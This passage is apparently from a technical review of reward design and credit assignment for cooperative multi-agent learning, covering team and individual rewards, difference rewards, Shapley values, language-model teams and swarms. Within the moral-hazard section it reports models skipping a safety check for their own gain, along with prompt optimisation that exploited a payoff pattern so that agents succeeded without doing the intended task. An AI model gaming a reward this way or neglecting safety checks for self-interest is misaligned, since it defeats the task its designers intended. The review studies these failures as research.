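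Individual reward, by contrast, discouraged agents from sending messages. An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates, so sending it brought the sender no reward. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were correct 5.6% of the time, against 1.8% for those that did, while their teams succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. This is a social dilemma, but the agents don't seem to have withheld their numbers strategically. The reasoning of silent agents mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of turns, and in almost half of turns they planned to send their number. Many received a teammate's message first, turned to their inbox and never sent their own number, a habit that individual reward reinforced.

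The broadcasting that developed under the team reward built on the prompt, which told agents to share their numbers and gave an example broadcast. The example's wording turned up in 23% of late messages, and its number, forty-two, made up a quarter of all the numbers that agents misreported. But agents under individual reward saw the same example and became less willing to share, so the prompt can't explain the difference between the two groups. Every reported run also included the token cost, so it is unclear how much of the agents' sparing use of messages comes from that.

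This experiment comes close to an informative test of the dispute over task rewards. The task required the agents to share information, and the message records show that they learned to do so without being rewarded for sharing itself. The claim that task rewards can't produce internal structure is therefore too strong. However, all four agents learned the same routine, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team reward also produces a division of labour.

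### Searching a maze

The other task in *s³* is a search that agents can divide among themselves. Each agent explores its own copy of a branching maze with three doors at every junction and 27 rooms at the far ends, one of which is the exit. The first agent to reach the exit wins for the whole team. Any agent could succeed alone, so the team has to beat the best of four agents that trained alone and don't communicate.

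Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on scripted demonstrations. In the team version, four explorers announced which branch they were taking and reported any that were empty. The table compares success on held-out mazes before and after reinforcement learning.

| Condition | After demonstrations only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 84.9% | 89.6% |
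| Individual reward | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Trained alone, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |

The trained team did 19 points worse without messages. Every agent saw the doors of a room in the same order, and without messages the agents tended to try the same one first. They did much worse when the exit lay behind the third door. Teams with messages did about equally well wherever the exit was, and their members visited far fewer of the same rooms.

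But most of this benefit came before any agent received a reward. Teams with messages were already 15 points ahead after the demonstrations, and they kept using the demonstrations' two standard messages throughout training, so the team reward improved an organization that the researchers had supplied. Without the demonstrations, the team reached only 13.5%, against 15.1% for the best of four agents trained alone, and the difference was not significant. Even with demonstrations, the team's 9-point advantage over the best of four was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, although a 7-point advantage with six agents remained significant.

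Individual reward did about as well as team reward in the maze. *s³* attributes this to the fact that any agent can reach the exit, so each one benefits from its teammates' reports. This gives agents a reason to read reports but doesn't fully explain why they would send them. The episode ends when anyone finds the exit, so an agent that helps a teammate get there first loses its own chance of a reward. Perhaps the agents had learned to report so consistently from the demonstrations that 200 rounds of training were too few to undo this habit.

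These results come from two tasks and models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, with one training run per condition. The study's six random seeds repeat only the evaluation, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. A gap as large as 93% against 13% probably wouldn't disappear with retraining, but the smaller differences in the maze might.

### Other teams trained on a shared reward

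*Avalon-M1* (2026) applies a similar idea to a much larger language model. It trains every agent on one collective advantage, with no credit for individual agents, and reports that they learn roles and a hierarchy. This result is weaker evidence about task rewards because the designers built in some of the organization. According to *s³*, a "CEO" agent hires specialists, and the reward penalizes it for hiring fewer than its budget allows. A single agent that reasoned for longer, using the same number of tokens, recovered about three fifths of the gain.

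In its review of earlier work, *Avalon-M1* also notes that on benchmarks based on the video game StarCraft, a standard algorithm trained on the team reward alone has matched methods that assign credit to individual agents. This suggests that a team reward isn't always too weak a signal. But equal scores don't show whether the teams were equally well organized.

The best-known older example is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which set one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated world with boxes, ramps and walls. After a preparation period, every hider received +1 at each step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents received no reward for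 touching objects.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million later the hiders were dragging the ramps away and locking them in place. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter, which surprised the researchers. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

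Baker and colleagues also report that hiders divided their labour efficiently, often fetching separate boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These figures are not very strong evidence of coordination without a comparison with hiders trained separately. The videos and descriptions of agents carrying different boxes are more persuasive than the counts, though their strength as evidence is harder to judge.

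The hide-and-seek agents needed a great deal of experience and an opponent that kept improving. With the standard settings, they took 132 million episodes to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. Runs that used a quarter as much data or less for each update never reached that stage. Each new strategy also made the other team's old one fail, which gave that team a new problem to solve. Three robots searching a building have no such opponent. The result fits Silver and colleagues' view that a simple reward is enough in a sufficiently demanding environment, but much of the difficulty here came from the opposing team.

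### When specializing pays

Agents have no reason to divide the work unless doing so raises the reward. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) shows when it does.

Suppose that two robots must search two floors, and each has one unit of effort to divide between them. The team reward combines these efforts in two steps. An *inner* function turns the two robots' efforts on a floor into a score for that floor, and an *outer* function turns the floor scores into the team reward. The *heterogeneity gain* is

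ΔR = best reward when agents may differ − best reward when all agents must divide their effort identically

Suppose two robots have to search two floors. If one robot is enough to search a floor, the floor's score could be the larger of the two robots' efforts there. If both floors matter, the team reward could be the lower of the two floor scores. Robots that behave identically then get a reward of at most 0.5, by each spending half their effort on each floor. If each robot takes a different floor, the reward is 1, a gain of 0.5. But if every door takes both robots to open, a floor's score is the smaller of the two efforts. Taking separate floors then earns nothing, so the robots should stay together.

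The table gives the gain for nine combinations.

| | Floor score: smaller effort | Floor score: average effort | Floor score: larger effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: lower floor score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward: average floor score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward: higher floor score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The general result depends on how the inner function responds to unequal effort. A function is *Schur-convex* if making the efforts more unequal, with the same total, never lowers its value, and *Schur-concave* if making them more equal never lowers it. Amir and colleagues prove that the gain from specializing is always zero when the inner function is Schur-concave. If the inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the team reward rises with every task's score, specializing raises the reward, unless the best that agents can do while behaving identically is to put all their effort into the same task.

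These results assume that each robot can divide its effort between floors. If each robot must choose a single floor, specializing can also increase the reward when a floor's score is the average effort. Two identical robots would leave one floor unsearched, so the lower score would be 0, compared with 0.5 if the robots searched separate floors.

Amir and colleagues then tested whether learning agents achieve these gains. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the learned gains matched the predictions. When they trained simulated agents to move to goals and to play tag, the sizes of the gains changed, but the theory still predicted which rewards would favour specialists. In one version of tag, for example, two chasers were rewarded only when they had caught both targets, which encouraged them to split up.

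A shared task reward may remove the need for a separate reward for division of labour. For example, a task reward for searching every floor already favours robots that split up, whereas a task reward for the best-searched floor doesn't. However, the theory describes the highest reward agents could earn, and they don't always find the policy that earns it, as in the climbing game.

Agents also don't need different neural networks to behave differently. When Amir and colleagues let agents with identical networks sense each other, the agents learned to act differently, and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. Similarly, in the maze teams in *s³*, four copies of one model took different branches because they had read each other's messages.

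### Whether learning settles

Agents that learn together can also keep disrupting each other's learning. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied when this happens using Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. Between 2 and 288 agents moved toward a single goal on grids of different sizes, with 50 repetitions of each condition. Yamaguchi measured how often all the agents reached the goal and how much their prediction errors varied during training.

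Three regimes appeared. On small, uncrowded grids, learning was stable and all the agents usually arrived. At the edge of this region, coordination was fragile: 18 agents on a 24-by-24 grid repeatedly learned to arrive together and then lost the ability. On larger or more crowded grids, the agents jammed and almost never all arrived. The agents shared one network, which received a label identifying the agent it was controlling. When Yamaguchi removed the label, the three regimes disappeared and no coordinated region remained. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive both the coordination and the instability.

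It may be premature to call these regimes phases, like states of matter. Yamaguchi drew the boundaries using the 60th percentile of the tested conditions, so there would have been boundaries whatever the results. On an almost empty grid, agents could also all reach the goal while ignoring each other. Each agent earned +1 for its own arrival at the goal, so the study did not test team rewards. Still, it shows that a reward that works for a few agents in a small space may stop working with more agents or a larger space.

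Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, looked for structure inside single agents trained on ordinary task rewards. They used six environments, from balancing a pendulum to a survival game called Crafter. They measured *causal emergence* in each agent's neural network, which is roughly how much its units together predict about the future beyond what they predict separately. In five environments, the measure changed over the long run in a direction associated with higher reward, with alignment scores between 0.35 and 1.00. In Crafter, the score was −0.95. Causal emergence in the first 20% of training also predicted the final reward better than any single standard measure of the network.

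Task rewards can accompany a reorganization inside an agent. But the standard measures aligned with reward about as well as causal emergence did, and combined, they predicted final reward better in four of the six environments. Pigozzi and Levin don't claim that causal emergence improves learning. Their "parts" are units in one network, so the result doesn't show whether a team of agents will develop roles.

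### Conditions for relying on a team reward

A team reward is most likely to be enough when agents can succeed early in training. In the sorting task of *s³*, about 3% of teams succeeded at the start. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of eight teams would succeed on about 22% of problems, so about seven of the 32 problems in each round of training would have a success to learn from.

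The early successes must also include the behaviour the designer wants. Without demonstrations, maze teams succeeded almost 6% of the time at the start, twice as often as sorting teams, yet they improved far less. They took the first door on 99.9% of their first moves, and solved 28% of mazes with the exit behind that door but only 0.3% of those with the exit behind the third. Maze teams could earn rewards without splitting up, so they had little incentive to do so. Sorting teams, by contrast, could hardly ever succeed unless their agents shared their numbers.

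A shared task reward is enough only if the task requires coordination. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes two agents that earned a high reward in Overcooked, a cooking game, without coordinating. Either agent could do the whole job alone in that kitchen. One did most of the cooking, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time, and they never handed each other anything. The paper also reports that seven agents divided into cleaners and eaters, without role labels, in a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. Teams of language models can have a similar problem called serial collapse, in which an orchestrator like Kimi K2.5's does all the work instead of delegating.

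A designer should also check that earning the reward requires the kind of coordination they want. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) shows that agents that learn together can adopt simple conventions instead of responding to what they observe. These conventions earn a good reward until the agents meet a partner that doesn't adapt to them. If the robots must work with unfamiliar partners after training, a team reward earned only with familiar ones is not enough.

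Finally, agents have to be able to affect each other in time. *s³* interrupts an agent's writing at least every 1,024 tokens so that the agent can learn of new messages, and a message wakes an idle agent immediately. Even so, all four maze agents announced their first branch before reading anyone else's announcement, and 40% of these announcements duplicated a teammate's, compared with 14% later in the search, when agents had had time to read. Duplicated announcements were also associated with lower success. *s³* reports no experiment that slows the messages down, so this condition has less direct support than the other two. The climbing game also suggests that timing matters, because its robots choose at the same moment and neither can tell the other beforehand that it is about to try action 1.

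## Giving each agent its own reward

Under a team reward, an agent can learn to do nothing. Robot C's undeserved credit for standing in the entrance hall should average out over many searches. The problem is harder when idleness is the best C can do for now. Suppose a skilled C would raise the team's success rate from 60% to 70%, but an unskilled C blocks the corridors and lowers it to 55%. Training on the team reward then teaches C to stay in the hall, where it never acquires the skill. Researchers call this the *lazy agent* problem. It gets worse as A and B improve, because C has fewer failures left to prevent.

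Teammates can also learn to stop using an agent. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained three language-model agents to answer questions. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. In one configuration, with a standard algorithm and the same reward for all three, the team stopped calling the search agent altogether. The team averaged 28.0%, compared with 42.1% for a single agent.

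### Paying agents for their own success

Rewarding each agent for what it achieves itself can put its interests in conflict with the team's. In *s³*, for example, individual reward discouraged agents from sending the numbers that their teammates needed.

Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. Suppose an action carries a penalty *c* for the agent who takes it, adds *V* to the team's output, and earns the agent a share α of that output. The team as a whole gains whenever *V* > *c*, but the agent gains only if α*V* > *c*. When α*V* < *c* < *V*, a self-interested agent won't take the action, even though the team would benefit.

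*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) builds this gap into a text game. Each agent has to choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only a teammate can find out which, by paying for a check and giving up the chance to earn 0.35 for its own work. In one version, a script played the partner and the team's success was worth 1 in total. With a fee of 0.10, checking cost the agent 0.45, so an agent that received less than 45% of the value of success was worse off if it checked.

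Some models followed this calculation closely. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when the share was set so that checking left it 0.05 worse off, and always checked when doing so left it 0.05 better off. Claude Opus 4.8 checked 14.8% of the time when it lost 0.05 and always when it gained 0.05. Fable 5, by contrast, checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking left it worse off, even though it could correctly identify which choice would leave it better off. In the full game, without scripted partners, Fable checked much less and stopped almost completely at a fee of 0.15. Raising the fee from 0 to 0.40 cut Opus's checking rate from 100% to 13.3% and its teams' success rate from 93.3% to zero.

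Malenfant described the payoffs to these models but did not train them on the payoffs, so the experiment shows how they respond to incentives, not what they would learn from them. Another experiment optimized the agents' prompts using their shared score for the whole game. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in the standard game always has the highest listed value, and the new prompt exploited this pattern, so the agents succeeded without the exchange of information that the game was meant to require. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

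### The difference reward

A designer would like a reward that is as personal as individual reward but never pays an agent for hurting the team. Let *G* be the team's score, *aᵢ* the action of agent *i*, and *a₋ᵢ* the actions of everyone else. Now subtract from the score any quantity *D* that depends only on the others:

reward of agent *i* = *G*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*) − *D*(*a₋ᵢ*)

If agent *i* alone changes its action, *D* stays the same, so the agent's reward changes by exactly as much as the team's score. This holds for any *D*, which leaves the designer free to choose one that removes as much as possible of what the others did. A natural choice is the score that the team would have had without agent *i*:

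difference reward of agent *i* = *G*(everyone's actions) − *G*(the same, with agent *i* absent or taking a default action)

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) called this the "wonderful life utility" in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. The name comes from the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed.

They judge a reward by two criteria. A reward is *factored* if a change in one agent's behaviour, while the others stay the same, raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the team's score. *Learnability* is how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own behaviour, divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's. An agent with a highly learnable reward can see the effect of its own actions without much noise from its teammates.

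Suppose three robots score one point for each distinct site they cover. Robots 1 and 2 stand on site A and robot 3 stands on site B, so the score is 2. If robot 2 moves to site C, the score rises to 3. Each robot's individual reward is 1 for standing on any site.

| Reward, before → after | Robot 1 (stays on A) | Robot 2 (moves from A to C) | Robot 3 (stays on B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 |
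| Individual | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Difference | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Before the move, removing robot 2 would leave both sites covered, so its difference reward is 2 − 2 = 0. After the move, removing it would leave site C uncovered, so its difference reward is 3 − 2 = 1. The individual reward gives robot 2 no reason to move. The team reward gives it one, but also rises for robots 1 and 3, which did not move. Robot 3's difference reward stays the same, but robot 1's rises because it is now alone on site A. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a designer cannot in general satisfy the first criterion and also make every agent's reward completely independent of the other agents.

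*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that the reward stays factored whichever default action the designer picks. If the default were "stand on A" instead of "be absent", robot 1 would earn 0 before and after robot 2's move, but robot 2 would still gain 1 by moving.

However, the difference reward only accounts for one agent changing its action at a time. If robots 1 and 2 both leave site A for site C, the score is still 2 and both still earn 0. The difference reward also wouldn't help the robots in the climbing game. With a fixed default, it subtracts the same amount from all of a robot's actions, so action 3 still looks best at first and the payoff of 7 is still an equilibrium. The difference reward makes the team's score easier to learn from, but agents can still get stuck on a joint choice that isn't the best one.

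### A crowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on 168 simple learning agents, each of which chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors was worth *x* × e^(−*x*/6), which peaks at six visitors, and the team's score was the sum over the seven nights. Because there were four times as many agents as seven nights of six visitors could hold, the best solution was to send six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

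The researchers compared the team reward, the difference reward and an equal share of the night's value. In a typical run, the scores after 2,000 weeks were 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal shares. Agents trained on the team reward eventually reached the optimum, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents trained on the difference reward.

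Equal shares failed even though they add up to the team's score. An agent on the crowded night earns practically nothing, while joining six others on a quiet night would earn it about 0.31. So it moves, as do others, until about 24 agents visit every night and the bar is always too full. Under the difference reward, the same move earns the agent about −0.03, because a seventh visitor slightly lowers the value of the quiet night. The agent therefore stays on the crowded night, where its presence barely lowers the team's score.

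In the bar problem, each agent could calculate its difference reward from the attendance on its own night, which is unusually convenient. The method recomputes the score with one agent removed, so it needs a known formula for the score. Because it ignores how the other agents would have reacted, it is less reliable when an agent's actions change what its teammates do later.

### Learned baselines and Shapley values

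When no formula for the score is available, a neural network can estimate it. COMA, short for "counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients", is a method that Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. It uses a centralized critic, whose estimate of the team's return is *Q*. In place of a default action, it subtracts the average over all the actions that the agent might have taken:

advantage of agent *i* = *Q*(actual actions) − average of *Q* over agent *i*'s possible actions, weighted by its policy

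Suppose that robot 2 chooses site A with probability 0.5 and sites B and C with probability 0.25 each, while robot 1 stands on A and robot 3 on B. The expected score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25. Moving to C has an advantage of 0.75 and staying on A has an advantage of −0.25, so training makes robot 2 more likely to move to C. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* had already proposed subtracting an average in this way and found the resulting reward more learnable than one that subtracts a default.

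COMA needs a critic that can accurately estimate the value of actions that nobody took. This is difficult in a large team because most joint actions never occur in training, and any errors in the critic's estimates distort the credit each agent receives. COMA also averages over all of an agent's possible actions, which is easy for a robot with ten moves but infeasible for a language model whose action is a whole message.

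The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, is a different way to divide credit. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the amount by which the score rises when it joins, averaged over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ over teams *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *G*(*S* with *i*) − *G*(*S*) ]

With robots 1 and 2 at site A and robot 3 at site B, robots 1 and 2 each arrive first at A in half of the possible joining orders. Their Shapley values are therefore 0.5 each, and robot 3's is 1. These values add up to the score of 2. The difference rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so no robot gets credit for site A. Shapley values look fairer, but calculating them exactly requires the score of every possible sub-team, which means 8 scores for three agents, 1,024 for ten and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

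Shapley values share out a team's result fairly, but they can also give agents a bad incentive. Suppose site A is worth 3 points, site B is worth 1, and another robot is already on A. A robot that joins it gets a Shapley value of 1.5, while one that covers B gets only 1. The robot is therefore rewarded more for joining A, even though the team would then score 3 instead of the 4 it would score if the robot covered B. The difference reward is 0 on A and 1 on B, so it favours B.

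### Credit in teams of language models

Teams of language models usually get one reward at the end, for a correct answer. A designer can avoid dividing it among the agents by freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator. Researchers who train the whole team have tried several ways of dividing the reward.

Feng and colleagues keep the shared reward and change only how it is scaled. As in *s³*, standard training compares each run with the average for the same question. Suppose five of eight runs succeed, but only one of the four runs that used the search agent does. The search agent's outputs then get an average advantage of about −0.8 relative to the overall success rate of 62.5%. Training therefore discourages most of what the agent wrote, even if it searched as well as possible. Dr. MAS compares each agent only with the runs in which that agent was active, so the search agent's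 average advantage is zero and its one success gets a larger advantage. Feng and colleagues prove that a mismatch between an agent's own average and the overall average can inflate training updates, and they blame such oversized updates for the case in which the team stopped calling its search agent.

With Dr. MAS, that team scored 43.8% instead of 28.0%. Using only each agent's own average gave 39.1%, and using only its own spread gave 42.9%. The overall gain of 15.2% on search tasks comes mostly from this team's improvement, since the other three search configurations improved by only about 1 to 2.4 points. On mathematics, the four configurations gained between 2.2 and 4.5 points. Dr. MAS prevents a kind of breakdown, but every agent in a run still receives the same reward, and Feng and colleagues say credit assignment remains unsolved.

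SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), does give agents different rewards. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers use tools such as web search to answer them. The paper presents its credit as an approximation to the Shapley value, but what it calculates is a difference reward:

credit of a worker = 1 if the team was right, otherwise 0 − the same with that worker's contribution masked

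SHARP gives each worker a credit of +1 if the team needed it to get the right answer, 0 if it made no difference and −1 if it turned a right answer into a wrong one. It adds this credit, with equal weight, to the team reward, along with a small reward for valid tool use. The planner receives a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero.

Averaged over four benchmarks, SHARP scored 32.56, against 30.81 for MATPO, the strongest method that used a shared reward. The paper's larger figure of 14.05% is an average improvement over multi-agent systems that include an untrained one. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the score rose from 47.00 to 50.76. It reached 48.00 when only the workers received the extra credit and 47.60 when only the planner did. The test set has only 200 questions, so even the full gain is seven or eight questions. The share of harmful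 subagent calls fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. The extra masked runs nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

Like the difference reward, SHARP gives no credit for redundant work. If two workers both find the answer, each gets 0, like the two robots on site A. A worker that checks a correct result gets 0 too. The planner's reward also seems open to exploitation, because a planner that knows the answer but leaves its workers to find it earns more than one that would have succeeded without them. The paper doesn't report this happening.

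Masking raises a further problem, because the other agents read a blank where they normally read a message. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that this shifts the estimated credit by an amount that more runs cannot reduce. The shift is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't affect which message looks best, but it distorts comparisons between agents.

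Their own method, C3, replaces one message with another. It rewinds the conversation to just before an agent wrote, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team continue from each one to the end. The credit of a message is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives. If one plan leads to a correct answer in three of four continuations and another in one of four, their credits are +0.5 and −0.5. C3 doesn't have to predict the outcome, because the team plays it out. A physical robot could not do this without returning its surroundings to their earlier state. In a survey of work up to May 2026, Zhang found no other method that explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages.

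To check these credits, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using 16 fresh continuations each. C3's ranking from four continuations correlated with this reference ranking at 0.69, compared with 0.29 for the ranking from a critic trained on the same data. They then trained a two-agent team, a planner and a solver, on mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, averaged over five training runs with answers limited to 512 tokens.

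| Method | Source of credit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | a learned critic | 69.3% |
| MAGRPO | one score for the whole run | 74.5% |
| C3 | replayed alternatives | 82.8% |

The advantage was smaller when agents could write up to 2,048 tokens. On average across four benchmarks, C3 then improved on the untrained team by 2.26 points and MAPPO by 1.17, with only one training run each. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, because it regenerates only what comes after the replaced message.

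Messages are harder to rank reliably in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. The main reason for the drop was that the first message in a long chain had hardly any effect on the final answer, so there was almost no difference to rank. Longer chains also need more continuations, because eight spread over five decision points leave fewer than two alternatives for each, which is too few to compare. Chen and colleagues did not train any team larger than two with C3, so its value for larger teams is unknown.

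C3 also assumes that the text contains everything that affects what happens next. If an agent has changed a database or sent an email, rewinding the text doesn't undo that. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) questions this assumption even for pure text, because a model that rereads a conversation may not return to exactly the same internal state it had when writing it. Chen and colleagues reply that the resulting error is close to zero on average.

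### Rewards a robot can measure itself

All these methods require someone to know the team's score, but a robot in a large swarm sees only its neighbours and cannot know how many items the swarm has collected. *Swarms can be rational* (Kaminka, 2025) proposes that each robot measure time instead. Each robot alternates between working and avoiding collisions, and the swarm's output should rise with the total time its members spend working. The robot's own contribution is then β*P* − α*C*, where *P* is its working time after a collision, *C* is the time it spent resolving that collision, β is the value of work and α is the loss from avoidance.

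A robot that maximizes only its own reward can hurt the swarm. Suppose one robot wants to enter the nest while another is coming out, and α and β are both 1. If the first robot pushes ahead, it loses 3 seconds and works for 17, while the other loses 9 and works for 11. If it backs off, it loses 5 seconds and works for 15, while the other loses 1 and works for 19. Pushing ahead therefore gives the first robot 2 more seconds of work but reduces the pair's total from 34 seconds to 28.

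Kaminka's solution is a difference reward. He assumes that without this robot there would have been no collision, so the others would have worked the whole time. Subtracting that imaginary output leaves

reward of robot *i* = β*Pᵢ* − α*Cᵢ* − (α + β) × total avoidance time of the other robots

The robot can't measure the last part either. It counts the neighbours it can see and assumes that each lost as much time as the robot itself has lost, on average, in earlier collisions. The table shows this estimate for the nest, using an average loss of 4 seconds.

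| | Push ahead | Back off |
|---|---|---|
| First robot's own contribution | 14 | 10 |
| Both robots' contributions | 16 | 28 |
| Difference reward, true times | −4 | 8 |
| Difference reward, estimated times | 6 | 2 |

With the true times, the reward is 12 higher for backing off than for pushing, which equals the swarm's gain. With the estimate, the reward again favours pushing, because in this collision the robot deducts the same amount for its effect on its neighbour whether it pushes or backs off. The estimate should work better where both robots lose about the same amount in a collision. Kaminka acknowledges that the estimate has no formal basis and that comparisons with other estimates were largely inconclusive.

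The approach has nevertheless worked in practice, according to Kaminka's summary of 15 years of experiments, which gives no figures. The experiments included Sony AIBO robots collecting cans, small robots searching for objects, and simulated warehouses. The robots learned only which collision-avoidance routine to use, and their swarms did better than swarms with hand-tuned routines. Rewards that accounted for a robot's effect on others did better than those that counted only its own time. Rewards based on time also worked as well as or better than rewards based on the task measure, such as the number of items picked up, perhaps because they give feedback after every collision. In most experiments, local rewards also led physically identical robots to split into groups that used different routines, although nobody rewarded them for being different.

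Local and collective gain match most clearly when a robot is alone, because its reward is then just its own contribution. When other robots are nearby, the two match only to the extent that time spent working produces something useful and the estimate of the neighbours' losses is accurate. Some robots learned to move about doing essentially nothing, because their program for the task was ineffective and working time had almost no value. The model covers robots that only need to keep out of each other's way, but not yet two robots that must carry a table together. Nobody has proved that robots learning separately from these rewards will reach the best outcome for the swarm.

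### Rewards that include other agents' rewards

Sometimes agents have separate goals and there is no team score to divide. In a game called Cleanup, each agent earns rewards for eating apples, but apples grow only if somebody cleans a river far from the orchard. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so greedy agents strip the orchard bare. Hughes and colleagues introduced both games in 2018 and tried to solve them with *inequity aversion*, an idea from behavioural economics:

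reward of agent *i* = own reward − α × average amount by which others are ahead − β × average amount by which *i* is ahead

An agent that loses part of its reward for eating while others clean has a reason to clean. If it loses reward for earning less than others, it has a reason to punish agents that take too much. Both penalties helped groups cooperate, though the effect depended on the game.

However, an agent can increase its adjusted reward by making everyone worse off, if doing so reduces inequality. Suppose α is 0.5, agent A earns 10 and agent B earns 4. B's adjusted reward is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. If B could disrupt the orchard so that both earned 3, its adjusted reward would rise to 3, so the reward is not factored in Wolpert and colleagues' terms.

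*From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) tested a related reward called *social value orientation* on groups of five agents. The designer gives each agent a target ratio of the others' average reward to its own, expressed as an angle, and penalizes the agent for deviating from it. At 45° the agent aims for equal rewards, and at 75° it aims for the others to earn, on average, about 3.7 times as much as it does.

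In Cleanup, a mixed group with an average target of 75° did best by a wide margin, and purely selfish learners did worst. Three agents in the mixed group mostly cleaned and two mostly ate. Agents rewarded for curiosity split in the same proportions but were less specialized. In Harvest, the best mixed group had an average target of only 15°, and these rewards made little difference. A designer would therefore have to know which kind of game the agents are in. Xiang and colleagues searched for the best settings for every method and reported the best point in training, so the results show what is possible after careful tuning. An agent can also meet a target of 75° by eating less, without helping anyone. Like inequity aversion, the method requires agents to know each other's rewards.

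In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang et al., 2020), each agent can give rewards to the others and learns which behaviour to reward. The recipients first update their policies using the rewards they received. The agent that gave them then works out how this update changed its own return and adjusts the rewards it gives. An agent that eats apples could learn that rewarding a teammate for cleaning brings it more apples. In the experiments, agents with this ability did much better than standard learners and often found a nearly optimal division of labour.

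The method depends on the rewarding agent predicting how others learn, which is difficult when they use an unknown algorithm or when many agents reward them at once. Each agent also chooses the rewards it gives to raise its own return, not the group's. It may reward a teammate for cleaning, which helps everyone, but it could also reward a teammate for keeping rivals out of the orchard.

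## Rewarding the team for exploring together

A difference reward gives agents credit for a success, so it can't help a team that never succeeds, such as three robots that haven't yet pushed the jammed door at the same time. An exploration reward, an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, gives them something to learn from until they succeed.

### Novelty and prediction error

The simplest exploration reward counts visits. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use

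novelty of a place = 1 / *N*^0.7

where *N* is the number of times the agent has been there. A first visit earns 1, a tenth about 0.2 and a hundredth about 0.04, so the reward fades as the agent gets to know the place.

Counting works badly for a robot with a camera, which almost never sees exactly the same image twice. *Prediction-error* rewards, often called curiosity, use a model that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. The agent's reward is the model's error, which is large in situations the model hasn't learned yet. A popular variant, *random network distillation*, uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output. The second network can do this only for observations similar to those it has trained on, so its error measures novelty.

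### Two buttons and a door

Researchers designed these rewards for single agents, and in a team the rewards can leave the most important situations unexplored. Suppose two robots are in separate rooms, each with 100 cells and one button, and a door opens only while both robots press their buttons. Together the robots have 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint states, and only one of them opens the door.

If each robot earns a novelty reward for its own cells, it can visit all of them in 100 steps. By then the pair has been in at most 100 joint states, or 1% of the total. If the robots visit their cells in unrelated orders, they have a 1% chance of reaching their buttons on the same step. Each robot now earns less for pressing its button again because the button is familiar, even though the two have probably never pressed their buttons together.

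Two robots in the same room would duplicate work, as Robot B did when it earned novelty rewards for rooms that Robot A had already cleared.

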